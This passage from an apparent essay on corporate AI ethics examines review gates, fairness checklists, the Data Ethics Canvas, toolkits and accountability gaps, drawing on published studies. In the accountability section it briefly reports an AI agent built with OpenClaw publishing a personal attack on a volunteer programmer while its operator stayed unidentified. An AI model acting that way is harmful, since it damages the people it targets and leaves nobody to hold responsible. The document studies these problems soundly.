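| Projects refused | Teams may stop proposing what they expect reviewers to reject | Microsoft's claim that it has declined some applications | In Chappidi and Singh's survey, abandoned projects mostly ended for practical reasons |
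| Products altered | The team might have made the change anyway | Safeguards in Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health | Reviewers got essential fixes but lost some arguments over features |
| Time of entry | Product teams can ignore an early warning | Meta's claim that AI flags problems while engineers write code | Red teams often started after the product was built |
| Incidents after approval | The count depends on how hard anyone looks | Microsoft's account of a logging fault in Copilot | Staff already knew about some faults that later made the news |

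A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. If Microsoft refused none of its 450 cases, the review might be a formality, or teams might know the rules well enough not to submit proposals that would fail. To find out which, someone would have to look at what happens before submission, for example by asking teams which ideas they dropped and why.

Changes to a project are easier to study if the company keeps the version the team first submitted. A researcher could then compare it with the launched version and ask whether a reviewer requested each difference. If Microsoft had published the first submitted version of Cowork, we would know whether the approval step was there from the start.

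Incidents need to be traced back to the review. In the Copilot case, outside researchers discovered that attackers could use the assistant to reach files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in another set of logs, found no evidence that customers had been harmed, and fixed the fault. Judging the review gate would also require knowing whether reviewers had considered this risk and, if so, whether they had missed the fault or accepted it.

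*Minimum Viable Ethics* recommends measuring how often a company approves a product that has crossed a warning threshold. Suppose 40 updates to a social media feed fail a fairness test in a year. If 38 of them launch unchanged, the test has little effect on what the company releases, whereas if only ten do, someone is acting on the results. One participant had added a fairness measure to the system their company used to compare versions of a product, but observed that "having people take action on it is another" matter.

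Even that figure wouldn't show what would have happened without the gate. That requires a comparison, which Meta is in a good position to make. It could send a random sample of its automated cases to human reviewers who can't see the AI's decision, then track the products on which the two disagree. This wouldn't settle every disagreement, since some harms take years to appear, but it would give outsiders evidence they could check instead of a general assurance that AI review works.

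### Box-ticking and routine

In Krieger's experience at Meta, some self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". This can happen because the people filling in the form want to launch and soon learn which answers lead to extra work. Questions written for last year's products may also not fit this year's, and a reviewer with more forms waiting may not look beyond a complete one. The list of sensitive terms is an extreme example, in which everyone does the assigned task properly and nobody asks about anything else.

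Compulsory reviews usually work better than voluntary ones. Before their reviews became compulsory, the ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics* spent much of their time looking for product teams willing to let them in. They ended up working with people who were already interested in ethics, who were presumably not the ones who most needed a review. Once a review was a normal part of every release, product teams expected it and had to think about possible harms beforehand. Reviewers also had more leverage in negotiations, though not enough to decide the outcome.

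Scale also matters, because nearly 2,500 cases a year is about ten every working day. A committee that debated each case from first principles would either take months or approve most in a few minutes, probably depending on how tired its members were and how senior the sponsor was. A standard set of questions at least applies equally to the chief executive's favourite project and a junior team's experiment. Protti argues similarly that automation applies Meta's standards more consistently.

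I think the reply is right about whether a review should happen and what should follow if a product fails. Both should be routine and hard to avoid.

It is less convincing about which risks reviewers consider, because a consistent process will repeatedly miss any risk nobody thought to ask about.

The first questionnaire is the most vulnerable point in the process. At both Microsoft and Meta, the product team's own answers determine how much scrutiny a product gets. If an engineer doesn't see how a feature could affect someone's job, the feature may never reach a reviewer who does. Microsoft's quality checks and Meta's audits are sensible responses, but both would be stronger if people outside the product team could send a project to human review. Meta's 2025 plan left that decision mainly to the team that wanted to launch the product.

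## Access to design methods: who can use them and whether the results count

Reviewers can act only on problems that somebody notices, so some Reformers try to get more people on product teams to use design methods. These include interviewing the people a product affects, watching them try an early version, and working through questions about possible harm. Companies often call this "democratising" design. The word can mean that a method is available, that staff have the skill to use it, that they have the time and permission to do so, or that the result can change a decision.

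### A serious problem two weeks before launch

Suppose the hiring software is two weeks from launch, and a designer notices that applicants have to drag their previous jobs into order with a mouse. Most blind applicants use a keyboard and a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, so they may not get past this step. Rebuilding the page would take three weeks. The company's release criterion won't catch the problem, because it compares men with women and counts only people who submit an application.

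A method for testing products with disabled people is available if a designer can find a guide to it on the company's intranet. Availability is the easiest kind of access to provide, since the company can give every employee the guide in an afternoon, but it achieves little by itself. The Reformers in Gray and colleagues' workshops had 73 building blocks to choose from and still narrowed their plans.

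A designer has the skill to test whether a page works with a screen reader if they can find people who use one every day, watch them without helping, and tell a fault in the page from a tester's unfamiliarity with it. A designer without that skill might ask a sighted colleague to turn on a screen reader for ten minutes. The colleague would struggle with every page, so the test would reveal little about the page being tested.

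A designer with time and permission can put other work aside for a week, pay five testers and show outsiders an unreleased product. People often do ethics work without this support. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* describes some practitioners who went beyond their job descriptions to try to connect different teams' work on fairness.

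Suppose the test goes ahead and four of the five testers can't get past the page. The product manager puts the repair on the list for the next version and launches on time. The designer had the guide, the skill, a free week and a convincing result, but blind applicants still can't apply. For the result to count, someone would need the authority to hold the launch, or a rule would have to require the repair before launch.

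The authority to delay a launch isn't enough by itself either, because a designer who couldn't test anything would be acting on a hunch.

### A fairness checklist that a team adapts

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, developed a checklist that follows a product through six stages: envisioning, defining, prototyping, building, launching and evolving it. In one scenario they showed participants, a product manager rewrites the general checklist for the team's product, shares it with the team and makes sure they use it. For the hiring software, part of the work might go like this:

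1. While envisioning the product, the team lists who will use it and whom it will affect. Microsoft's version of the checklist warns that considering each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several.
2. While defining it, the team decides what data it needs and looks for possible harms, such as a form that works badly for some applicants.
3. With a prototype ready, the team tests it on a range of people and compares the results between groups, even if the software has already met its fairness criteria.
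4. If the tests reveal a harm, the team fixes it. If the team can't, it records why, plans what to do later and considers calling the work off.

The third step would probably have exposed the dragging problem months earlier, because the team would have had to test with people even when the numbers looked good. Such tests are how a team finds problems that its criteria don't cover. The fourth step is weaker, because a team can consider cancelling the work and then carry on.

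Madaio and colleagues involved practitioners because checklists had gone wrong in other industries. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted. Pilots combined items or skipped ones that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists.

The researchers held 14 interviews and 27 workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. In the first round of workshops, participants used coloured dots to mark checklist items that would be particularly easy or hard to carry out. They thought a checklist could turn improvised fairness work into an official process and strengthen the position of people who pushed for it, provided the checklist fitted the team's existing routine and had the organisation's support. This is good evidence about what practitioners want from a checklist, but the study didn't test whether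 products became fairer.

Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations adapted the same checklist to their own products. Adapting it required planning, negotiating with colleagues and persuading managers, which employers tended not to value as responsible AI work. The discussions could help a team agree on what it meant by fairness, but they also raised the question of who owned the process.

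Careless adaptation can remove important questions from a design method. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that reused a documentation template from one dataset for another that seemed similar. The first version lacked sections that proved highly relevant to the second dataset, and the team left them out again. Similarly, a team that deletes the questions about disability from a checklist for internal software might later reuse the shortened checklist for a public application form.

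### The Data Ethics Canvas

The Data Ethics Canvas is a single page of questions about a project that uses data. The Open Data Institute, a UK nonprofit, first published it in 2017 and recorded 3,525 downloads in 2024. The questions, grouped under 15 headings, cover where the data come from, whom the project affects, what its effects might be, and what the team will do about them. Anyone may use or adapt the canvas, and teams can answer the questions in any order and at any stage of a project.

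Most teams seem to use the page in a workshop. A facilitator picks the questions that suit the project and perhaps adds an example from the same industry. People with different jobs answer the questions together, compare their concerns, and try to agree on which problems are real and what to do next. Using the page doesn't ensure that anyone carries out the agreed actions.

*Brokering Ethics*, by Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, is the fullest study of how the Canvas is used. Between January and April 2025, they interviewed 22 people who had used it since June 2021. Seven worked at the Open Data Institute, and the others each came from a different organisation. About half had used the Canvas to help other organisations, often as trainers or consultants.

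The interviewees liked that the Canvas took little effort to start using. One found the word "playbook" off-putting because it suggested a lot of reading, whereas the Canvas was one page. Another could show it to colleagues who wondered why anyone was questioning their project, as proof that "We're not just making this stuff up". A guideline had helped the developer who wanted longer passwords in much the same way.

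A third interviewee described technical staff who were uninterested in ethics until a Canvas session, after which they accepted that they should consider ethics when analysing data. This is encouraging, but Worth and colleagues didn't interview the technical staff.

Several people found the sessions, which lasted one to three hours, too short to assess a project properly or work out what to do about it. Nearly all the sessions involved only the organisation's own staff (interviewees mentioned just a couple with outsiders present), so a team could discuss blind applicants at length without consulting any. Eight interviewees had difficulty applying the Canvas to AI, and one pointed out that it didn't cover environmental damage.

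Worth and colleagues also list the ways in which the Canvas influenced projects, and identify the interviewees who described each one:

| What followed from using the Canvas | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| A project went ahead because people saw ways to deal with their concerns | 5 |
| A consultant recommended how to proceed | 3 |
| A project did not go ahead because it was too risky | 2 |
| Staff wrote down the challenges and returned to them in later decisions | 2 |
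| Staff added items to a risk register | 1 |
| Senior decision-makers received an assessment of the project | 1 |

The table covers 12 of the 22 interviewees, some of whom appear twice. The two cases in which a project didn't go ahead suggest that a page of questions can contribute to the kind of decision Praveen wanted.

The five projects that went ahead are harder to judge. The Canvas may have helped people find good solutions to real problems, or an afternoon of serious discussion may have made them comfortable with projects they should have dropped. Worth and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for details of specific projects, since organisations are reluctant to share them, so a reader can't tell which happened.

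Follow-up was inconsistent, and facilitators often didn't know whether anyone had acted on a session, or even whether it had produced a clear list of actions. None of the organisations formally evaluated whether using the Canvas had changed anything. One interviewee said the Canvas identifies possible harms but "doesn't link to the enforcement work".

Two interviewees did something about this. One built a set of adapted canvases that a product manager could use to check how thoroughly people had considered the issues. Another ran a workshop to convince senior staff that ethics deserved more attention. This advocacy led to a reform that made ethics activities compulsory, with strict requirements to act on any concerns.

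Most of the interviewees were champions of the Canvas, and they were recalling up to four years of work. The sample probably leaves out people who tried it once and gave up. Two of the three authors were part-time employees of the Open Data Institute, though neither had been directly involved in designing or deploying the Canvas. All of this probably makes the Canvas look better than it is, yet even its supporters often couldn't say what had changed.

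### Google's moral imagination workshops

Google's workshops aim to make ethics part of how engineers see their job, at an early stage when a team is still deciding what to build. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, had run more than 50 of them over two years. They argue that review boards mostly get involved late, and that training one engineer doesn't help much if the rest of the team isn't interested. Each workshop has four steps:

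1. In the reflection step, team members describe what they value about their work and how the world would look if their technology succeeded everywhere. They agree on the most important values and look for conflicts between them.
2. In the expansion step, facilitators present a story about the team's technology 5 or 10 years in the future, which ends on a cliffhanger. Team members argue opposing sides, consider different kinds of harm, and imagine that they don't know which of the affected people they would be. The philosopher John Rawls called this last device a "veil of ignorance".
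3. In the evaluation step, they use moral theories as different ways to look at a hard choice, and try to agree on how to resolve it.
4. In the action step, they write "responsibility objectives", which can go into the product's requirements or the team's official goals.

The last step is the most promising because it can turn ethics work into an official goal, which a product team is less likely to put off. If the hiring team had made it an objective that people who use screen readers can complete every page, the designer could point out two weeks before launch that the team had missed its own target, rather than having to ask for a favour.

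The team writes its own objectives, however, and may choose ones that are easy to meet. The objectives also don't bind an executive who never attended the workshop. Lange and colleagues, who all worked at Google, say their paper argues for the approach and doesn't measure its effects, which they were studying separately. They call the early results encouraging but don't report them.

### What toolkits assume about influence

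Checklists, canvases, guides, cards and software for measuring bias are often described as toolkits. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined the assumptions these toolkits contain about the people who use them. They searched for toolkits in mid-2021, as a practitioner might, and from the 57 they found, chose 27 that gave specific guidance and showed some sign of use.

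Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists. Those that went further typically encouraged people to reflect on their own or talk with their team, without explaining how this would lead the organisation to change. The Deon checklist aims to remind developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". A set of cards from the design company IDEO recommends that anyone on a team should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" when something seems wrong.

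The designer at the hiring company could raise that flag today, but the card doesn't help if the product manager has promised the software to a customer and nobody else on the team wants to miss the deadline. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, included resources to help staff organise at work to gain more influence.

People outside the company had even less of a role. Many toolkits included instructions to consult those a system might affect, but little advice on how to find them or what say they should have. Their role was to provide information. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit was an exception, with questions for community groups to put to policymakers and technology vendors.

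Wong and colleagues want toolkits to help staff map who holds power over a decision, ask for time and resources, and act together. Their sample was only 27 toolkits, all in English and chosen for variety, so newer ones may do better. Such help is also a lot to expect from a toolkit, since technology companies helped produce 16 of the 27 and have an obvious reason not to teach their employees how to organise against management.

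A more modest improvement would be to start every toolkit with a step for identifying who can act on the result and when they need it. The designer would then know who approves the launch before spending a week on tests, and could ask that person what evidence would justify a delay.

### Whether a method or a code changes decisions

Researchers have mostly studied whether people find these tools easy to use. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, reviewed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations were small and took place in artificial settings, and few examined whether the tool caused the intended change. A tool can be easy to use without causing that change. The designer might find the accessibility guide clear and quick to use, yet the product might still launch unchanged.

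One experiment tested whether a code of ethics, rather than a design method, affects decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as its lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version.

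Everyone then responded to 11 situations by choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". In one, a developer could stay late at the office or take the data home on a personal hard drive. About 10% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the hard drive, compared with 11% of those who had not. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people who had seen the code and those who had not in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

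This is evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a 15-point difference in a single situation, and less after correcting for the 11 situations tested. The biggest gap among professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code and 50% of the rest chose the same action. Students showed almost no gap on that question (45% and 47%), so the professionals' gap may well have been due to chance.

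The comparison was also demanding, because the control group had heard about strong ethical standards too. The experiment measured what people said they would do, without pressure from a boss or a deadline. At work, those pressures might weaken a code's effect, or the effect might be stronger because an employee can cite the code when refusing a request.

McNamara and colleagues did find that a news story might influence decisions. One situation in their study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company used software to cheat on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built the cheating software, while the other students were more willing to. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result gives some support to Praveen's idea of having a team imagine headlines about its project.

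In *Ethically Aligned Design*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) studied what happens when people have to use a method. They observed five teams of four or five students at a Finnish university who were designing prototypes of futuristic products. The course required the teams to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics. Its steps go from reviewing the background of a problem, through comparing solutions and their consequences, to making and defending a decision.

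The students disliked the method and were unhappy with what it gave them. They cared more about whether their product would be useful. Using the method still led them to discuss ethical issues, reflect on their own responsibility, and record in writing what they had decided and why. Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an ethical tool has an effect, even when people use it unwillingly.

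They also conclude that the effect ends when the outside pressure does. That is plausible given how the students felt, but the study reports no follow-up after the course, so the conclusion is closer to a prediction than a measurement. The study also had no comparison group, and teams that simply had to discuss ethics for an hour might have done as well.

The method didn't settle who was accountable. Some teams said they had only made a prototype, and others passed responsibility to the eventual user. Real product teams can make similar excuses, such as blaming the supplier of a model or the customer who misused it.

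These two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they give a Reformer a reason to ask for a compulsory step that leaves a written record, not just a document that staff may consult. The fact that pilots skipped checklist items suggests that making a step compulsory is not enough. Someone also has to read the record and notice when a team has rushed through the step.

A large company could run a better test by randomly dividing its product teams into three groups. The first would get only the accessibility guide. The second would also get a paid week for testing. The third would get both, plus the right to delay a launch until a senior manager replied in writing to the team's findings. People who didn't know which group a team was in would then count the changes made before launch.

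If 20% of teams in one group changed something and 40% did in another, the company would need about 80 teams per group, or 240 across all three groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company the size of Microsoft could probably run this experiment, but a startup couldn't. The experiment would show whether staff mainly lack methods, time or influence, which interviews can only suggest.

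### Opening specialist methods to everyone

People disagree about who should use these methods. Many companies have far fewer design researchers than product teams, so if only researchers may interview users, most teams never will. An engineer who watches a blind applicant get stuck is likely to take the problem more seriously than one who reads about it in a report. If the engineer sees the problem at the prototype stage, fixing it might take a day.

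The main objection to wider access is that untrained people use the methods badly. They ask leading questions, test on colleagues, or stop when they get the answer they want. This matters less when they find a problem than when they find none. If an inexperienced engineer sees one blind person fail to complete a form, the problem is real, however clumsy the test was. If the engineer tests five people and finds no problem, that shows very little. A test of five random users would miss a fault that affects one user in ten about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a test of five sighted colleagues would always miss a fault that affects only blind people.

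A sensible rule would let anyone use these methods to raise a problem but require a specialist's involvement before a team may cite the results as proof that a product is ready. This keeps most of the benefit of early warnings and limits the damage from shallow tests.

Specialists also have reason to worry about their jobs. A manager who sees product managers doing their own interviews may decide that the company doesn't need researchers. This would probably be a false economy. In the Canvas study, the quality of a session depended heavily on experienced facilitators who knew which questions to drop and which to press. If a company dismissed people with that experience, its remaining staff could still use the methods but would get less out of them.

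Another concern is that wider use of design methods makes it easier to appear to consult people. If the hiring company interviews five blind applicants and launches the page unchanged, it can still advertise that it designed the software with disabled people. The applicants have given up an afternoon and received at most a fee. If the company had to publish what participants asked for and what it did about each request, it would find it harder to hide that it had changed nothing.

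### Workers' participation in Scandinavia

Participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help to design it, began with the more ambitious aim of increasing workers' influence over technology at work. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with researchers, led by the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, to study how computers were affecting its members. They first planned to produce reports, but later counted as results only what the union and its local branches did to gain this influence.

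One outcome was a series of "data agreements" with employers, which gave workers a right to information about new computer systems and a formal role in planning them. Workers learned about the technology so that they could negotiate over it. Some workplaces also had elected shop stewards who specialised in computing.

Later projects developed the design methods further. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, researchers and Nordic graphic workers' unions designed computer tools for newspaper production. Typographers tried out page layout on mock-ups made of materials like plywood and cardboard, so they could object to a design before anyone wrote the software.

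Technology companies can copy the mock-ups used in participatory design without adopting the agreements that accompanied them. Tejo and Silva (2024), in *Navigating Ethics and Power Dynamics through Participant-Designer Journey Mapping*, note that participatory design was created to address power imbalances, yet designers typically make the final decision. Participants often see the designers as more powerful and don't know how to contribute effectively.

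Tejo and Silva propose a map on which designers and participants mark where they will meet during a project, where tension might arise and who decides what. Three design professionals preferred the idea to nine alternatives, but they judged short descriptions and hadn't used it on a project. The map also doesn't deal with managers who overrule the designer. At the hiring company, the product manager could reject changes that the designer and five blind applicants had all agreed on.

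The Scandinavian approach had limits of its own. Sweden's Co-Determination Act of 1976 required employers to negotiate with unions before major changes, but an employer could still go ahead if the talks failed. The unions also had members, bargaining power and sympathetic governments, which a designer at a company without a union can't reproduce by running a workshop.

Unions represent workers, but many of the people a product affects work elsewhere or are looking for a job. A union at a firm that buys the hiring software could negotiate for the firm's recruiters but wouldn't normally represent the applicants. The software company could instead give a disability organisation the right to delay the launch until its members can complete the form. That would give them much more influence than inviting five people to a test, and the company would give up some control over the launch date.

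## Accountability structures: responsibility without authority

Suppose the hiring company launches its software with the page that blind applicants can't use, and a disability organisation asks how this happened. Under Bovens' definition of accountability, someone at the company should have to explain the decision, take questions, and face consequences if the explanation is poor. This can go wrong in four ways.

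When a company buys a web page with a form from a supplier, nobody may take responsibility for testing it with screen readers. The company's engineers may assume the supplier has tested it, while the supplier assumes each customer will test the finished form.

When several people share responsibility for a launch, each may assume that someone else has checked the work. For example, six managers might sign a launch form without trying the page, each relying on the other five signatures. If the launch goes wrong, all six apologise, though none of them had tested it.

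The company might instead send its accessibility lead, whose job description makes them responsible for accessibility. The lead had asked for three more weeks to rebuild the page, and the product manager had refused. The lead would then be answering for a decision they had no power to make, which *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) calls "nominal responsibility".

The person who made a decision may never have to answer for it. For example, a head of sales promises a customer a launch date, then moves to another division. A letter about the decision goes to customer support, and nobody forwards it to the person who made the promise.

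Nguyen and colleagues based their account of such failures on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They found 48 passages about responsibility spread across an organisation so that nobody takes the blame, but only six about nominal responsibility, where the blame falls on someone who couldn't act. They warn that these counts don't measure how common each problem is, though the counts do suggest that people have given much more thought to the first problem than to the second.

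They also argue that under some arrangements, no amount of effort can make anyone accountable. In their main example, an AI agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, and for over a week nobody could identify who was running the agent. A company is in a better position because it can record which employee runs each agent and change who has to sign what.

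### The job of an ethics owner

The accessibility lead is one kind of ethics owner, an employee who has to get ethical concerns into a company's ordinary work. Moss and Metcalf's *Ethics Owners* (2020), based on interviews and observation in Silicon Valley, describes the job as "translating public pressure into new corporate practices". If newspapers run many stories about biased hiring tools, for example, the ethics owner has to work out what a product team can do about them.

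Moss and Metcalf list six tensions in the ethics owner's job. An owner's personal ethics may differ from the company's. Owners can argue more easily for limiting a harm than for doing users some good. The work varies with the company's business model, and the usual metrics don't capture its effects. The company knows about its users but not about other people it affects, such as applicants who gave up on the form. And ethical problems depend on context, so a solution for one team may not suit the next.

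Owners are expected to manage these tensions rather than resolve them, while protecting the company's profits. They therefore work for the people whose decisions they are supposed to question.

In 2019, Metcalf, Moss and boyd identified three beliefs in technology companies that conflict with ethics work: that technology can solve most problems, that talent rises to the top, and that markets know best. At the hiring company, these beliefs might lead managers to think that engineers can patch any fault later, that engineers this good would have noticed a serious one, and that customers would leave if the product were bad. But the customers are employers, who may never hear from the people who couldn't apply.

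### What stopped ethics workers from acting

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked for the practical obstacles that accompany those beliefs. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Most interviewees worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers, one of whom worked at Google, also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

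Most colleagues were friendly to the ethics workers interviewed and said they wanted to help, but the ethics workers couldn't require them to act, and product managers controlled the time and money. Fixing a biased dataset might mean collecting new data, paying people to relabel the old data, or finding staff to run a fairness evaluation. If the company hadn't set aside money for this, the ethics worker had to ask the product team to pay from its own budget.

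Sam, an interviewee who had left a large technology company for a nonprofit, described the usual reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." (All names are pseudonyms.) Product managers weren't entirely free to answer differently, because leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. A product manager could allocate the weeks before a deadline but might not be able to move the deadline itself. Ethics staff often arrived near the end of those weeks, after the team had trained its model.

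Company metrics made the problem worse. Many companies have a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, that everyone is supposed to increase, and staff who want a promotion have to contribute to it. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping people engaged, worked on the case for slowing some activity on its platform to prevent harm. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing it. He never saw evidence that strong. Such evidence is hard to produce because a company can't count the people who would have been hurt, even though it can measure a fall in engagement within days.

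Reorganisations also gave James three bosses in three months, and he couldn't find out what the company had already tried. Such changes are particularly damaging for people without formal authority, who rely mostly on relationships. If a product manager agrees to fix the form in the next version and then moves to another team, the promise lapses because their successor didn't make it.

With so little support from the organisation, individuals took on the risk. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, realised that if a serious problem emerged near a launch, he would be the one to find it and tell the team to stop. He wasn't senior enough to make that decision and had no protection if people resented it, so he left. Others feared for their careers too, and many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups.

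Siva, a director who didn't work on ethics, told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness problems "rarely surface". Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. It seems Siva had the authority to make product decisions without having to answer that criticism.

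The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but product managers are the people such a team most needs to reach.

As in other interview studies, the sample may be skewed, and here the people most afraid of their employer probably declined to take part. A small minority of participants described compulsory impact assessments, with a committee to approve sensitive uses, and most of them liked these procedures. Deng and colleagues found in their review that such procedures have since become more common.

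### Decoupling

Ali and colleagues explain their findings through decoupling, an idea from the sociology of organisations. Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation says it does and what it actually does, or between what it does and the results it is supposed to get. For example, a head teacher can announce a new teaching policy but isn't in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

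In the first kind of decoupling, the hiring company publishes a principle that its software will be fair, but the product team launches it without testing for fairness. In the second, the team runs the test, files the result and launches the software unchanged. The second is harder for outsiders to spot because the company can truthfully say that it tests every product.

Ali and colleagues expect the second kind to be widespread in AI ethics. Companies are under pressure to be open, so being caught ignoring their own policy would be embarrassing, but it is hard to measure whether a product has become more ethical. A company therefore takes little risk if it sets up an ethics team, lets it do real work, and keeps that work separate from product decisions.

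This is a reasonable prediction, but the interviews are better evidence of the first kind than of the second. An ethics worker knows when a team refuses a test or ignores a recommendation. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made at least one recommendation that was not implemented. To find the second kind, somebody would have to check whether the people affected were any better off.

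Reformers need to know whether teams are skipping the fairness test or running it and ignoring the result. If teams are skipping it, making it compulsory might solve the problem. If they are ignoring the result, a compulsory test adds only paperwork, and the company needs to attach a consequence to failing.

Decoupling can happen even when everyone is honest. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, pointed out that an ethics team wouldn't exist without some support from leaders. Those leaders could sincerely want both fair software and a launch in March. But if they make one team responsible for fairness and another for the launch date, neither is responsible for what happens when the two conflict, and the team with the money and the deadline usually wins.

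### Moral stress in a city's technical team

In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in the government of an unnamed major European city, so the profit motive probably doesn't explain all of it. The city had worked with citizens and businesses on a manifesto for the responsible use of data, and then spent five years putting it into practice. Its ethics experts and designers had created a toolkit to fit the way its technical teams worked.

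One of the researchers spent five weeks with two teams, attended online meetings before and after, and worked on one of their projects, a route planner for people with impaired mobility. The researchers conducted 13 interviews and sat in on 45 meetings. Their account focuses on the team that kept using the toolkit.

The toolkit is a workshop built around a table-sized poster. A team first agrees what its project is for and whom it serves, then connects the manifesto's values to the project. The team scores itself on each value, lists the risks where it scored badly, and decides which to tackle. The last part of the poster is a brief that the team cuts off and hangs by its desks. The city's experts also recommend that one team member take charge of continuing the work, a role the researchers call Ethics Owner.

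In this team, the person responsible was Nadine, a data scientist. After each workshop she turned the ideas into tasks on the backlog, the list from which the team chose its work every three weeks, because anything not on the list wouldn't get done. One idea was to plan for a second type of user with more complicated needs. Nadine wrote in that task that a designer had to be involved, because she worried somebody would forget. Her colleagues valued this work, but she disliked the title, which she said felt "heavy".

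The toolkit also made the team's role in the organisation less clear. Technical staff had been responsible for what was feasible, legal staff for what was allowed, and managers for political choices. Now the technical staff kept noticing things that were feasible and legal but still seemed wrong. They had built a model to measure the usable width of pavements for wheelchair users, then realised that it could also detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots. Officials could use it to fine people without making the pavements easier to use.

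The team felt responsible because it had built the model, but it didn't control what other departments did. When senior managers wanted an internal version of ChatGPT, team members kept asking who it was for and why they were building it. They had become unofficial gatekeepers who were expected to notice problems but had no clear right to refuse a project.

Rattay and colleagues call the result moral stress, the anxiety of not knowing whether you can meet your moral obligations. Team members were frustrated and repeatedly asked the visiting researcher what they were doing wrong. They seem to have been doing the exercise well. They had learned to see more problems but had no more authority to address them.

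This also explains how it could happen in such a favourable setting. A less committed team might have dropped the toolkit after one workshop and stopped worrying, but this one persisted, and the manifesto set standards it couldn't meet, such as that the use of data should benefit everybody. Nadine even wondered whether a good route planner would take pressure off the city to fix its pavements, which no app could do. Team members talked openly and shared the strain with each other. But the managers above them hadn't been through the same change, so the team had nowhere to take a vague but serious doubt.

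The researchers think they could see the stress so clearly because the team felt safe admitting it. People in a harsher workplace might suffer just as much and say nothing.

The study covers one team and began months after the team first encountered the manifesto, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Excitement about ChatGPT was also putting pressure on the team and probably caused some of the anxiety. Rattay and colleagues recommend support such as debriefing sessions, and argue that clearer mandates alone wouldn't be enough. I agree that some of these choices would trouble whoever made them. But the team wouldn't learn from a debriefing who decides what happens to the pavement model, whereas somebody at the city could tell them.

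### When harm is always another team's concern

The city team felt responsible for some things it could not control. By contrast, many interviewees in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) did not feel responsible for everything they influenced. The 27 interviewees, all but one of them men, worked on AI at companies and universities or contributed to open-source projects. They generally accepted that AI could do harm but thought dealing with it was somebody else's job.

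Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. A programmer can use a part without knowing how it works inside, which saves a great deal of effort. This becomes a problem when people also assume that their responsibility ends at the edge of their own part.

The further people were from the final product, the easier they found it to disclaim responsibility. One person compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipes, and didn't see how he could have stopped a customer from using the pipes as gun barrels. An engineer who had built a translation demonstration from existing components didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software, because others had written it. He also didn't think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because the client who launched the final service would be responsible for them.

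Even people close to the customer could pass responsibility to others. A technical lead whose company built virtual reality services for defence clients was relieved that programme managers handled the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Each of these people has a point. The translation engineer can't foresee every use, and no project would finish if everyone had to investigate everything. But his choice of components affects how biased the client's service will be, and the client may not know enough to check. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result across whole supply chains a "nobody's fault" environment, where each participant can plausibly blame another.

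The same thing happens inside companies, often with ethics assessment forms. A user experience researcher who talked to customers thought he could contribute to an assessment, but it wasn't his role because engineers usually filled it in. An engineer on a body-scanning product did have a form to fill in, but felt that answering its questions about the wider business would exceed his authority. Other teams gave the paperwork to contractors, who were badly placed to change anything they found.

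Staff may also be left out of decisions they agree with. One interviewee learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked the chance to be involved. A team that hears only the outcome doesn't learn what was wrong with the contracts, so it may propose similar ones again.

Widder and Nafus suggest three responses. A company could keep the division of labour but spell out who completes which part of a model card, and let each later user of the model add to the card. It could strengthen the connections, for instance by asking suppliers harder questions and putting the answers in contracts. Or it could give up modularity and build software slowly with the people who will use it, as one project did over 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers to create a patient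 intake form.

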